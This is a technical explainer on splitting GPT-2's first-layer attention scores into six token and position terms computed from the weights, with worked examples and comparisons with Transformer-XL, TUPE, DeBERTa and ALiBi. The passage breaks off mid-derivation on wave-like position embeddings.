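# Splitting transformer attention scores into position and token terms from the weights

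## What an attention score is made of

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by mixing information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all current language models are transformers. The mixing operation is called attention. For each pair of positions, the network computes an attention score, and the higher the score, the more information flows from one position to the other.

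An attention score depends on the tokens at two positions and on the positions themselves. In some models, the score is a sum of one part due to position, one due to the tokens and one due to both. Anyone with the trained weights can then compute each part without running the model. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues used this approach in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) to split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into six terms.

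They asked two questions. The first was why attention in early layers tends to favour nearby positions, although nothing in GPT-2's design requires it. The second was how the model combines the fragments of a word into a representation of the whole word, a process called detokenization. GPT-2 has to do this because it receives many words in fragments, such as "sapiens", which arrives as "_sap" and "iens", neither of which means anything alone. Attention from "iens" back to "_sap" is an obvious candidate for the first step of detokenization, and this pair is enough to show how the model computes a score.

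### From text to vectors

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, and researchers usually study the smallest. Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2* lists its dimensions as 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of width 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 entries and a maximum of 1,024 positions. Each head uses vectors of width 64, which is 768 divided by 12.

The vocabulary consists of subword tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built it with byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur side by side. Common words end up as single tokens, and rarer ones stay in pieces. The tokenizer, the program that splits the text, counts a leading space as part of the token, shown by the underscore in "_sap". "Hello" at the start of a text and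 "Hello" after a space are therefore different vocabulary entries, numbers 15496 and 18435.

Every vocabulary entry has a token embedding, a vector of 768 numbers learned in training. The full table has 50,257 × 768 numbers, about 38.6 million, which is nearly a third of the 124 million parameters listed for this model size in Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*. The embedding of "iens" is the same after "_sap" as after "Al", where it would complete "Aliens", so any difference between the two cases has to come from the context.

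Position needs a vector of its own. Attention has no built-in notion of order, as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, so a model that uses it must get information about position from somewhere else. Without such information, the first-layer score between "iens" and "_sap" would come out the same whether the two stood side by side or five hundred tokens apart. GPT-2 has a second table for this purpose, with one position embedding for each position from 0 to 1,023, and it adds the two vectors:

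$$x_i = e_{\mathrm{ID}_i} + p_i$$

Here $\mathrm{ID}_i$ is the vocabulary number of the token at position $i$, $e$ is its token embedding, and $p_i$ is the position embedding. If "_sap" is at position 499 and "iens" is at position 500, the first layer receives $e_{\text{\_sap}} + p_{499}$ and $e_{\text{iens}} + p_{500}$. This addition makes the later algebra possible, because a product of two sums expands into a sum of products.

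Before attention comes layer normalisation, which brings the vectors to a common scale. It subtracts from the 768 numbers their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a trained multiplier $\gamma$ and a trained offset $\beta$ to each coordinate:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The original transformer normalised after each sub-layer, but Radford and colleagues moved this step to the sub-layer's input, so in GPT-2 it comes between the embeddings and the first attention scores. Subtracting the mean and rescaling coordinates act on each part of a sum separately, so the score can still be split after these operations. Dividing by $\sigma$ complicates the split, because $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum $e + p$ and therefore depends on both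 token and position.

### From vectors to a score

An attention head turns each normalised vector into a query and a key, two vectors of width 64. The query serves when the position is the one that attends, the key when it is one that others may attend to. Each head has its own matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$, of size 768 × 64, and its own bias vectors $b^Q$ and $b^K$, all fixed by training:

$$q_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)\,W^Q + b^Q, \qquad k_j = \mathrm{LN}(x_j)\,W^K + b^K$$

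The attention score is the dot product of the query at the current token, position $i$, with the key at a context token, position $j$:

$$s_{i,j} = q_i\,k_j^{\top}$$

A dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the 64 products. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Because $W^Q$ and $W^K$ differ, the score does not simply measure how similar two tokens are. A head can give "iens" a high score with "_sap" and a low one with itself, and swapping the two tokens changes the score.

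GPT-2 small has 144 heads. The 12 in the first layer take the same input vectors and differ only in their parameters, so they give the same two fragments 12 different scores.

### From scores to attention weights

The softmax function turns the scores of one current token into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(s_{i,j}/\sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{m=0}^{i}\exp\left(s_{i,m}/\sqrt{64}\right)}$$

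Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues explained that if the coordinates of the query and key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have a variance equal to the head width, and such large scores would push the softmax to extremes where training nearly stalls.

The sum stops at $i$ because the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next token, so it must not have access to that token. When "sapiens" is split into "_sap" and "iens", only "iens" can attend to the other fragment, so if the model assembles the word anywhere, it does so at the position of "iens" or later.

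Suppose a text has three tokens, some first word followed by "_sap" and "iens". With "iens" as the current token, a head computes the invented scores 8, 24 and 16. Dividing by 8 gives 1, 3 and 2, and the exponentials of these are about 2.7, 20.1 and 7.4. The attention weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so about two thirds of the attention goes to "_sap".

Adding 100 to all three scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. The weights depend only on how the scores differ between context positions, so we can drop any part of the score that is the same for all of them.

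The exponential also turns sums into products, so if the score is the sum of a position part and a token part, each contributes a factor to the weight before normalisation. A lead of 8 points in either part multiplies that part's factor by about 2.7, and a lead of 40 points multiplies it by about 148. Moderate preferences for near positions and for a certain token can therefore combine into a very strong preference for that token when it is near.

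### What follows the softmax

The attention weights determine which tokens the head takes information from. The information itself is in a third vector, the value, which the head computes from each context token with another trained matrix. The head averages the values using the attention weights, and an output matrix maps the result from width 64 back to 768. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these two functions are separable, since one pair of matrices determines which positions a head attends to and another pair determines what it moves from them. A high score between "iens" and "_sap" therefore doesn't show what the head does with "_sap" when it attends there.

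The outputs of all heads go into the residual stream, the vector at each position that starts as $x_i$ and to which every layer adds its results. A feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then applies two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them to each position separately. It can transform what attention has brought to a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. Attention and the MLP together form one layer, and GPT-2 small has 12 layers.

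From the second layer on, the vector at "iens" contains the output of the first layer's heads and MLP as well as its token and position embeddings. That output depends on the rest of the text, so attention scores split exactly into token and position terms only in the first layer.

### Other ways to encode position

GPT-2 uses learned absolute position embeddings. It learns one vector for each position and adds it to the input embedding of the token at that position. Vaswani and colleagues had used fixed vectors made of sine and cosine waves, but they also tried learned ones and found nearly identical results. One drawback of learned embeddings is that positions beyond the last trained one have no vector.

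ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases) replaces position embeddings with a penalty, subtracted from each score, that is proportional to the distance between the two tokens. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced the method, in which each head's penalty has a slope fixed before training. In a model with 8 heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, so the score of a token ten positions back drops by 5 in the steepest head and by 0.04 in the flattest. ALiBi subtracts the penalty after dividing the score by the square root of the head width, so a penalty of 5 reduces the attention weight by a factor of about 150.

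Rotary position encoding (RoPE) also leaves the input unchanged. In every layer, it rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions, in many two-dimensional planes at once. Position then enters the dot product only through the distance between the two tokens, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. GPT-2 handles position in an older way, so findings about it do not automatically apply to models that use RoPE.

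The old scheme has one advantage for research, which is that any preference for nearby tokens produced by the position embeddings comes from training, and researchers can look for it in the parameters. GPT-2's position table starts out as random numbers, with nothing to show that position 499 is next to position 500. ALiBi's designers, by contrast, built in a preference for nearby tokens, and Kamoda and colleagues think much the same may be true of rotary encoding.

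### Analysis from the model weights alone

Most research on the inside of language models runs them on text. In probing, researchers feed the model many inputs, record its internal vectors and train a small classifier to detect some property from them. For example, they might collect the vectors at "iens" from thousands of sentences and test whether a classifier can tell which ones had "_sap" in front. If it can, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. If the prediction after "iens" shifts when the copied vector comes from a text without "_sap", that vector mattered for the prediction.

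Both methods show only how the model behaves on the inputs that someone chose. A head that matters only for the names of chemicals will seem unimportant in a study that uses the names of presidents. A larger sample reduces the risk of missing such a head but doesn't remove it. Patching also requires choosing which components to replace.

Analysing a model from its weights alone means using the trained matrices to work out what it would compute for any input. This is feasible in the first layer because the number of possible input vectors is finite. GPT-2 has about 51 million, one for each of its 50,257 tokens at each of 1,024 positions. Elhage and colleagues applied this approach to small transformers without MLPs, where the token part of a head's scores becomes a table with one row and one column for each vocabulary entry. For GPT-2, such a table has about 2.5 billion cells for each head.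 Elhage and colleagues left out biases and layer normalisation to simplify the algebra. Kamoda and colleagues keep both, so their formula gives the same attention weights as the real first layer.

This result has the advantage of not depending on anyone's choice of prompts. If a head's parameters give "iens" a higher token term with "_sap" than with any other entry in the vocabulary, that is true whatever text the head processes. However, a table of all possible pairs does not separate common pairs from absurd ones. Most of the 2.5 billion pairs hardly ever occur side by side in English, and the parameters do not list the ones that do. To find out which scores matter in practice, Kamoda and colleagues had to go back to text, both to count which tokens follow each other and to measure attention weights on real documents.

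## The six terms of a first-layer attention score

Layer normalisation and two bias vectors come between the sum $e + p$ and the attention score, so the score does not immediately expand into token and position parts. Kamoda and colleagues therefore first move as much of the computation as possible into the query and key matrices and drop terms that don't affect the softmax output, leaving every attention weight unchanged. The algebra below is for a single head.

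### Folding layer normalisation into the matrices

The first step of layer normalisation, subtracting the mean of the coordinates, is a linear operation, so a matrix can do it. With $\mathbf{1}$ for a row of 768 ones and $I$ for the identity matrix,

$$x - \mu(x) = xM, \qquad M = I - \tfrac{1}{768}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{1}$$

In three dimensions, $M$ would turn (1, 2, 6) into (−2, −1, 3). Multiplying each coordinate by its own $\gamma$ is also a matrix product, with a matrix that has $\gamma$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Layer normalisation then becomes

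$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}\,M\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma) + \beta$$

Inserting this into the formula for the query gives

$$q = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}\,\underbrace{M\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W^Q}_{\tilde W^Q} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta\,W^Q + b^Q}_{\tilde b^Q}$$

The tildes mark the folded parameters. The key has the same form, with $\tilde W^K$ and $\tilde b^K$. Anyone with the trained model can compute the folded parameters once and use them for every text.

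The matrix next to $\beta$ has to be the original $W^Q$, as in the line-by-line derivation in the appendix by Kamoda and colleagues. For example, suppose all 768 coordinates of $\beta$ were equal. Layer normalisation adds $\beta$ after subtracting the mean, so this offset reaches the query in full. Multiplying it by the folded matrix $\tilde W^Q$ would subtract the mean again and reduce the offset to zero.

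Folding of this kind is common in transformer interpretability research. Elhage and colleagues mention that layer normalisation can be merged into the neighbouring matrices up to a variable scale. This scale is $\sigma(x)$, the only part of the operation that a fixed matrix cannot absorb, because it depends on both the token and its position.

### Why the key bias has no effect

With the folded parameters, and with $\sigma_j$ short for $\sigma(x_j)$, the score is

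$$q_i k_j^{\top} = q_i\,\tilde W^{K\top}\frac{x_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j} + q_i\,\tilde b^{K\top}$$

The last product does not depend on the context position $j$. If it equals 3.2 when "iens" is the current token at position 500, it adds 3.2 to the scores of all 501 positions that "iens" can attend to. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so we can drop the product. Kamoda and colleagues conclude that the key bias is "completely meaningless". The same argument applies in every layer, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 768 = 9,216 trained key biases that never affect its output. The argument fails in models with rotary encoding because a key bias's contribution there depends on distance.

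The softmax compares scores across the context positions available to one current token. The query bias stays because its product with the key differs between context tokens. The key bias drops out because its product with the query is the same at every context position.

Writing out the query in what is left gives

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{x_i}{\sigma_i}\,W^{QK}\,\frac{x_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j} + b^{QK}\,\frac{x_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

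$$W^{QK} = \tilde W^Q\,\tilde W^{K\top}, \qquad b^{QK} = \tilde b^Q\,\tilde W^{K\top}$$

From here on, "score" means this reduced score, which differs from the one GPT-2 computes by a constant for each current token.

$W^{QK}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix and $b^{QK}$ is a vector of width 768. Using them avoids an arbitrary choice, since many pairs of query and key matrices produce the same scores. For example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves the scores unchanged. Elhage and colleagues also analyze the combined matrix, but note that running a model this way would be very inefficient. $W^{QK}$ has 589,824 entries, while the query and key matrices of one head have 98,304 in total.

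### Expanding the product

Kamoda and colleagues call the part with $W^{QK}$ the comparison term, because it involves both the current token and the context token. They call the part with $b^{QK}$ the self-assertion term, because it depends on the context token alone, as if that token asserted its own relevance to whatever came later. In the first layer, $x_i = e_i + p_i$, where $e_i$ is short for the embedding of the token at position $i$. Substituting the sum for both tokens turns the comparison term into four terms and the self-assertion term into two:

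$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{i,j} ={}& \underbrace{\frac{e_i W^{QK} e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{T^{ee}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_i W^{QK} p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{T^{pp}} + \underbrace{\frac{e_i W^{QK} p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{T^{ep}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_i W^{QK} e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{T^{pe}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\frac{b^{QK} e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}}_{T^{e}} + \underbrace{\frac{b^{QK} p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}}_{T^{p}}
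\end{aligned}
$$

In a comparison term, the first letter stands for what the current token contributes and the second for what the context token contributes.

The query is the sum of a token part, a position part and a bias, and so is the key. Their dot product therefore has nine terms, and the softmax cancels the three that contain the key bias, leaving six.

| | Key: token part | Key: position part | Key: bias |
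|---|---|---|---|
| **Query: token part** | $T^{ee}$ | $T^{ep}$ | cancels |
| **Query: position part** | $T^{pe}$ | $T^{pp}$ | cancels |
| **Query: bias** | $T^{e}$ | $T^{p}$ | cancels |

### What each term measures

Take "iens" at position 500 as the current token and "_sap" at position 499 as the context token.

$T^{ee}$ measures how strongly the head favours "_sap" when the current token is "iens", regardless of their positions in the text. If the first layer helps to put "sapiens" back together, $T^{ee}$ is the natural term to examine. The table of 2.5 billion token pairs contains the numerators of $T^{ee}$.

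$T^{pp}$ measures how much a pair of positions, such as a query at 500 and a key at 499, adds to the score regardless of the tokens there. Its table is far smaller because the causal mask leaves only 524,800 pairs of positions.

$T^{ep}$ pairs the current token with the context position, so it measures how strongly "iens" favours position 499, regardless of the token there. A head could use this term to make a closing bracket attend further back than a comma does. $T^{pe}$ pairs the current position with the context token, so it measures how strongly position 500 favours "_sap", regardless of the token at position 500. A head could use this term to favour line breaks more strongly late in a text than near its beginning. Each of these mixed terms has about 51 million possible numerators.

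The self-assertion terms do not depend on the current token. $T^{e}$ measures how much attention "_sap" attracts from any later token, and $T^{p}$ does the same for position 499. Their numerators form two lists, one of 50,257 numbers and one of 1,024.

These two terms exist only because GPT-2 has biases. Kamoda and colleagues note that newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no biases in their linear layers, so this part of the analysis does not apply to them. Removing GPT-2's query bias alone would not eliminate the two terms, because the normalisation offset $\beta$ also contributes to $b^{QK}$.

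### A worked example

Vectors of width 2 are small enough to do the sums by hand. Let every $\sigma$ be 1, leave out the division of scores by 8, and let

$$W^{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b^{QK} = (0.5,\ 1)$$

The current token has token embedding (1, 0) and position embedding (0, 1). It can attend to a far token A, with token embedding (1, 0) and position embedding (0, 0.5), or to a near token B, with token embedding (−1, 0) and position embedding (0, 1).

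Multiplying the current token's embedding by $W^{QK}$ gives (2, 1), and multiplying its position embedding gives (1, 1). The dot product of (2, 1) with A's token embedding is 2, so $T^{ee}$ is 2 for A, and for B it is −2. The other terms follow in the same way:

| Term | Far token A | Near token B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T^{ee}$ | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| $T^{pe}$ | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| $T^{e}$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
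| $T^{pp}$ | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| $T^{ep}$ | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| $T^{p}$ | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Score** | **5** | **−0.5** | **5.5** |

The totals agree with a direct calculation. The current token's full vector is (1, 1), which $W^{QK}$ turns into (3, 2), and adding the bias gives (3.5, 3). The dot product of this result with A's full vector, (1, 0.5), is 5, and its dot product with B's full vector, (−1, 1), is −0.5.

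The purely positional terms, $T^{pp} + T^{p}$, sum to 2 for the near token, B, and 1 for the distant token, A. In a softmax over A and B alone, they would give B 73 per cent of the attention. With all six terms, A gets 99.6 per cent. A head's parameters can therefore favour nearby positions while the head attends almost entirely to a distant token, if its token terms are strong enough.

### The same score with different terms

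The expansion is exact but not unique. Adding any vector $c$ to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves each sum $e + p$ unchanged, so all values of $\sigma$, all scores and all attention weights also stay the same. The six terms change, because they depend on $e$ and $p$ separately.

In the example, let $c = (1, 0)$. The current token now has token embedding (2, 0) and position embedding (−1, 1). A has (2, 0) and (−1, 0.5), and B has (0, 0) and (−1, 1). The scores are still 5 and −0.5, but the gap between A and B comes about differently:

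| Term | A minus B, original | A minus B, after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| $T^{ee}$ | 4 | 8 |
| $T^{pe}$ | 2 | −2 |
| $T^{e}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $T^{pp}$ | −0.5 | 0 |
| $T^{ep}$ | −0.5 | −1 |
| $T^{p}$ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Score** | **5.5** | **5.5** |

After the shift, the token term $T^{ee}$ appears twice as decisive. The mixed term $T^{pe}$ has changed sign, so a claim such as "this position favours A's token over B's" is no longer true. B's lead in the purely positional terms has shrunk from 1 to 0.5.

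The shift only moves amounts between terms that share the same context part. The gap in $T^{ee}$ grew by 4 and the gap in $T^{pe}$ shrank by 4, so together they still contribute 6. $T^{pp}$ and $T^{ep}$ together still contribute −1. The total due to the context token (7 in the example) and the total due to the context position (−1.5) therefore do not change. In GPT-2 these totals stay only approximately fixed, because $\sigma_j$ varies from one context token to the next.

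The sum for every token at every position stays the same only if the same vector $c$ is added to every token embedding and subtracted from every position embedding. This is because the change in each token's embedding must cancel the change in the position embedding at all 1,024 positions. If all coordinates of $c$ are equal, the shift has no effect, because the folded matrices subtract the mean over coordinates. This removes the ambiguity in one of the 768 dimensions of $c$ but does not determine $c$ in the other 767.

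Training doesn't determine them either. GPT-2 also uses its token embeddings at the output, where it scores each candidate next token by the dot product of its embedding with the final vector. Adding $c$ to every token embedding adds the same number to every candidate's score, which doesn't change the output of the softmax over the vocabulary. The shifted model therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the original and has the same loss on any text, so the value of $c$ in the published model depends on the random starting values and the course of the optimisation.

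The shift matters for the study of detokenization because it can change the $T^{ee}$ ranking of context tokens for one current token. It adds $c\,W^{QK} e_j^{\top}$ to the numerator for context token $j$, and this amount differs between context tokens. The amount is the same for every current token, so differences between current tokens do not change, at least before the division by $\sigma$. In the example, a second current token with embedding (0, 1) has a $T^{ee}$ gap of 2 between A and B before the shift and 6 after it. The first current token's gap is larger by 2 in both cases.

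So if $T^{ee}$ is higher for "_sap" than for "Liber" by a much larger margin when the current token is "iens" than when it is "tarian", that holds for every choice of $c$. But if "_sap" has the highest $T^{ee}$ of all tokens when the current token is "iens", that may not hold for every $c$, because part of its lead could be a general preference for "_sap" that another choice of $c$ would assign to $T^{pe}$.

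Kamoda and colleagues use the trained model's two embedding tables unchanged and do not discuss the shift. Elhage and colleagues warn of a related problem, which is that the entries of a query–key table are not comparable between different current tokens and there is no clearly right way to normalise them. This is again because adding a constant to every entry for a current token does not change the softmax output. Attention depends on each value's lead over the other entries for the same current token, so a value of 20 for "iens" with "_sap" and a value of 15 for "tarian" with "_sap" do not show that "iens" attends to "_sap" more.

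### What centring does

The same ambiguity arises in the analysis of variance. If a field's yield is modelled as a fertiliser effect plus a soil effect, adding 10 to every fertiliser effect and subtracting 10 from every soil effect leaves every predicted yield unchanged. Statisticians usually resolve this by requiring each set of effects to average zero and stating the overall mean separately.

Applied to GPT-2, this means subtracting the average token embedding $\bar e$ from every token embedding and the average position embedding $\bar p$ from every position embedding:

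$$x_i = m + (e_i - \bar e) + (p_i - \bar p), \qquad m = \bar e + \bar p$$

If $\sigma$ is constant, the score again splits into six terms. On the key side, $m$ adds the same amount to every context position, so it cancels. It acts like a bias on the query side, so the self-assertion terms use $b^{QK} + m\,W^{QK}/\sigma$ in place of $b^{QK}$. Any general preference for certain tokens that had been part of $T^{ee}$ or $T^{pe}$ then moves to $T^{e}$. $T^{ee}$ retains only how one current token's preferences differ from the average over all current tokens.

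If the vocabulary in the example contains only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), its mean is zero, so the original gap of 4 in $T^{ee}$ is already the centred value. After the shift, the two entries are (2, 0) and (0, 0), with mean (1, 0). Subtracting this mean restores the gap of 4.

Centring makes results reproducible, but they depend on which average is used. A plain mean over the 50,257 vocabulary entries counts a rare fragment as much as "the", while a mean weighted by frequency in text depends mostly on a few hundred common words. Switching between the two shifts every centred embedding by the same vector, which changes $T^{ee}$. Neither mean is more correct, so anyone relying on a single term can compute it with both and keep the findings that hold under each.

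The matrix $M$ inside the folded parameters also subtracts a mean, but it averages over the 768 coordinates of a single vector, so it does not centre the embeddings across tokens or positions.

### Architectures that keep position and content apart

Several research groups had already expanded a transformer's attention score, to build a different model. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) designed *Transformer-XL* to use context beyond a fixed length of text. It processes a text in segments and keeps the internal vectors of earlier segments as additional context. Absolute position embeddings would be ambiguous across segments, because the third token of every segment, for example, would have the same one.

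They expanded the standard score into four terms, which correspond to the numerators of $T^{ee}$, $T^{ep}$, $T^{pe}$ and $T^{pp}$, and then replaced parts of each. On the key side, a fixed vector $R_{i-j}$ made of sine and cosine waves, which depends only on distance, took the place of the position embedding. On the query side, two trained vectors $u$ and $v$ took its place. The model also has separate key matrices for content and for distance:

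$$e_i W^Q W_E^{K\top} e_j^{\top} + e_i W^Q W_R^{K\top} R_{i-j}^{\top} + u\,W_E^{K\top} e_j^{\top} + v\,W_R^{K\top} R_{i-j}^{\top}$$

The term with $u$ depends only on the context token, as $T^{e}$ does in GPT-2. Dai and colleagues call it a global content bias and the term with $v$ a global positional bias. They replaced the current position with a trained constant because they saw no reason why a preference for certain words should depend on the current token's position. Because position enters the score only as a distance between tokens, a trained model can also handle longer contexts than those it was trained on. On one data set, the attention length was 384 in training and 1,600 in evaluation. Surveys from *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) describe the Transformer-XL score using the same four parts.

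A year later, in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) expanded the first-layer score of BERT, which learns by filling in masked words and, like GPT-2, adds token and position embeddings. They saw little reason for a word to be linked to an absolute position, particularly as BERT's training examples combine sentences from different places. They plotted the four parts of the score for a batch of sentences, and the two parts that combine a token with a position looked uniform. They also objected to using one pair of matrices for both word meanings and positions, which are very different kinds of information.

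TUPE (Transformer with Untied Positional Encoding) drops both mixed terms and gives positions their own pair of matrices, which adds about 1 per cent more parameters. On GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, the average score rose from 82.96 to 84.47 after equally long training. More than half of that gain came from one test, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 55.19 to 63.09. TUPE also treats the special symbol at the start of each input differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the mixed terms.

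The mixed terms look uniform, but this was judged by eye from one model and one batch. It also depends on the choice of $c$, which can be shifted freely. A different $c$ would add vertical stripes to the plots, the same for every current token. Whatever the choice of $c$, a word's position in the text hardly changed which words it favoured.

He, Liu and colleagues (2020) chose nearly the opposite design in *DeBERTa*. Their model represents each token by one vector for content and another for its position relative to the other token, and the score again has four parts. They kept both mixed parts and dropped the position-only part because, they argue, it adds little when positions are relative. To show why relative position matters, they give the example of "deep" and "learning", which are much more closely connected side by side than in different sentences. The model adds absolute positions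 only after the last layer, just before it predicts the masked words.

| Part of the score | GPT-2, first layer | Transformer-XL | TUPE | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token, context token | $T^{ee}$ | kept | kept | kept |
| Current token, context position | $T^{ep}$ | kept, uses distance | dropped | kept, uses distance |
| Current position, context token | $T^{pe}$ | becomes a bias for each context token | dropped | kept, uses distance |
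| Current position, context position | $T^{pp}$ | becomes a bias for each distance | kept, own matrices | dropped |

TUPE and DeBERTa disagree less than the table suggests. Ke and colleagues state that their objection concerns absolute positions and is compatible with results in which distance-based mixed terms improve performance. There is no reason to expect a word such as "learning" to attend more to position 499, but it may well attend more to the position just before its own.

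All three architectures build the split into the model's definition. They never add a position vector to a token embedding, so a constant can't be shifted from one to the other. GPT-2 does add them, so its terms have to be reconstructed after training, and a convention is needed to make them definite. From the second layer on, however, "content" in the three architectures means the internal vector at a position and no longer the token embedding alone.

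### Token tables from trained models

Other researchers used the expansion to analyse existing models. Elhage and colleagues called the table of scores for all pairs of tokens the query–key circuit. In the notation above, it is the numerator of $T^{ee}$ without the folded normalisation. They mentioned position only briefly, noting that the calculation for standard position embeddings amounts to multiplying the combined query–key matrix by those embeddings. This gives the numerators of the other comparison terms.

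They also point out that a coordinate that always equals 1 can replace the biases. Adding this coordinate to $e + p$ gives the nine-part table directly, with the constant as the third part of both the query and the key.

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the approach from small attention-only models to all the parameters of trained transformers. They multiplied parameter matrices by the token embeddings, so that each entry corresponds to vocabulary items. For an attention head, this again gives a table of token pairs, which they computed for GPT-2.

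According to Kamoda and colleagues, this analysis ignores layer normalisation. In a token table computed without $\gamma$, some of the 768 coordinates count for too much and others for too little. Without $\sigma$, a token with a large embedding gets scores that are too extreme, because normalisation would shrink its vector in the real model. Without $\beta$, the table lacks part of $b^{QK}$, and therefore part of the general preference for certain context tokens that $T^{e}$ measures.

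## Position terms and the preference for nearby tokens

Only $T^{pp}$ and $T^{p}$ have no token embedding in the numerator, so they are the natural place to look for the cause if GPT-2's first layer prefers nearby tokens regardless of what the text is about. Tokens still affect both terms through the divisor $\sigma$, but if $\sigma$ is roughly constant, the parameters alone determine the two terms.

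### A score that rises with position

For a fixed $\sigma$, $T^{p}$ is a single list of 1,024 values in each head. Of the 12 first-layer heads, Kamoda and colleagues examine heads 1 and 7 (counting from 0) most closely. In both, the values rise steadily along the list, so position 400 has a higher value than position 300 for every token that can attend to both.

By itself, such a list favours late positions, but the causal mask turns this into a preference for recent ones. When the current token is at position 200, every later position has zero weight, so the highest remaining values belong to positions 200, 199 and 198. When the current token is at position 500, they belong to 500, 499 and 498. This works for almost every current position, with exceptions at the very beginning and end of the position table, where the embeddings have unusual variances.

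ALiBi's distance penalty turns out to do the same thing. For a context token at position $j$ it is $m(i-j)$, and subtracting it from the score adds

$$-m(i-j) = -mi + mj$$

The part $-mi$ is the same for every context position, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining part adds $m$ for each step towards the end of the text. Like $T^{p}$, it depends only on the context position. If $T^{p}$ rises by $a$ points per position, the matching ALiBi slope is $a/8$, because the division by 8 applies to $T^{p}$ but not to ALiBi's penalty.

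When the position term falls linearly with distance, the attention weight shrinks by the same factor with every step back. ALiBi has such a slope, and *Beyond Sinusoids* (2026), which proposes another position encoding, describes it as exponential locality with no oscillation. With a slope of 0.2 points per position in $T^{p}$, each step back reduces the weight by about 2.5 per cent, and the weight halves every 28 positions.

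GPT-2's position terms only partly resemble ALiBi's penalty. ALiBi applies a linear penalty in every layer and at any text length, whereas GPT-2's terms end at position 1,023, take this exact form only in the first layer, and need not be linear.

The rise in $T^{p}$ does not depend on how the model divides its input between token and position embeddings. Again for fixed $\sigma$, subtracting a constant vector $c$ from every position embedding changes all 1,024 values by the same amount, so their differences stay the same.

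### Why waves can encode distance

$T^{pp}$ depends on two positions, so it has a separate curve over the context for each current position. Kamoda and colleagues plot the curve for a current token at position 500. In both heads it undulates and is high near position 500, so $T^{pp}$ also favours nearby tokens.

Kamoda and colleagues connect this shape with a finding about RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words and has learned position embeddings like GPT-2's. By their account, Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023) found that RoBERTa's position embeddings become wave-like in training and that these waves help the model attend to nearby tokens. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so a rising $T^{p}$ would pull attention towards the end of the text even from a token near the beginning. To favour a token's neighbours on both sides, the model needs a term that compares positions. Yamamoto and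 Matsuzaki saw different trends in causal models and left them for later work.

A short calculation shows how waves can produce a preference for a certain distance. Suppose two coordinates of the position embedding move around a circle as the position increases, by an angle $\omega$ per position:

$$p_i = (\cos \omega i,\ \sin \omega i)$$

Let $w_{11}, w_{12}, w_{21}, w_{22}$ be the entries of the 2 × 2 block of $W^{QK}$ that acts on these coordinates. Multiplying out and applying the usual formulas for products of sines and cosines gives

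$$
\begin{aligned}
p_i W^{QK} p_j^{\top} ={}& \tfrac{w_{11}+w_{22}}{2}\cos\omega(i-j) + \tfrac{w_{21}-w_{12}}{2}\sin\omega(i-j) \\
&+ \tfrac{w_{11}-w_{22}}{2}\cos\omega(i+j) + \tfrac{w_{12}+w_{21}}{2}\sin\omega(i+j)
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line depends only on the distance $i-j$. The bottom line depends on $i+j$, and it vanishes if $w_{11}=w_{22}$ and $w_{12}=-w_{21}$, which means that the block only rotates and rescales vectors. What is left is a single wave,

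$$r\cos\bigl(\omega(i-j)-\varphi\bigr)$$

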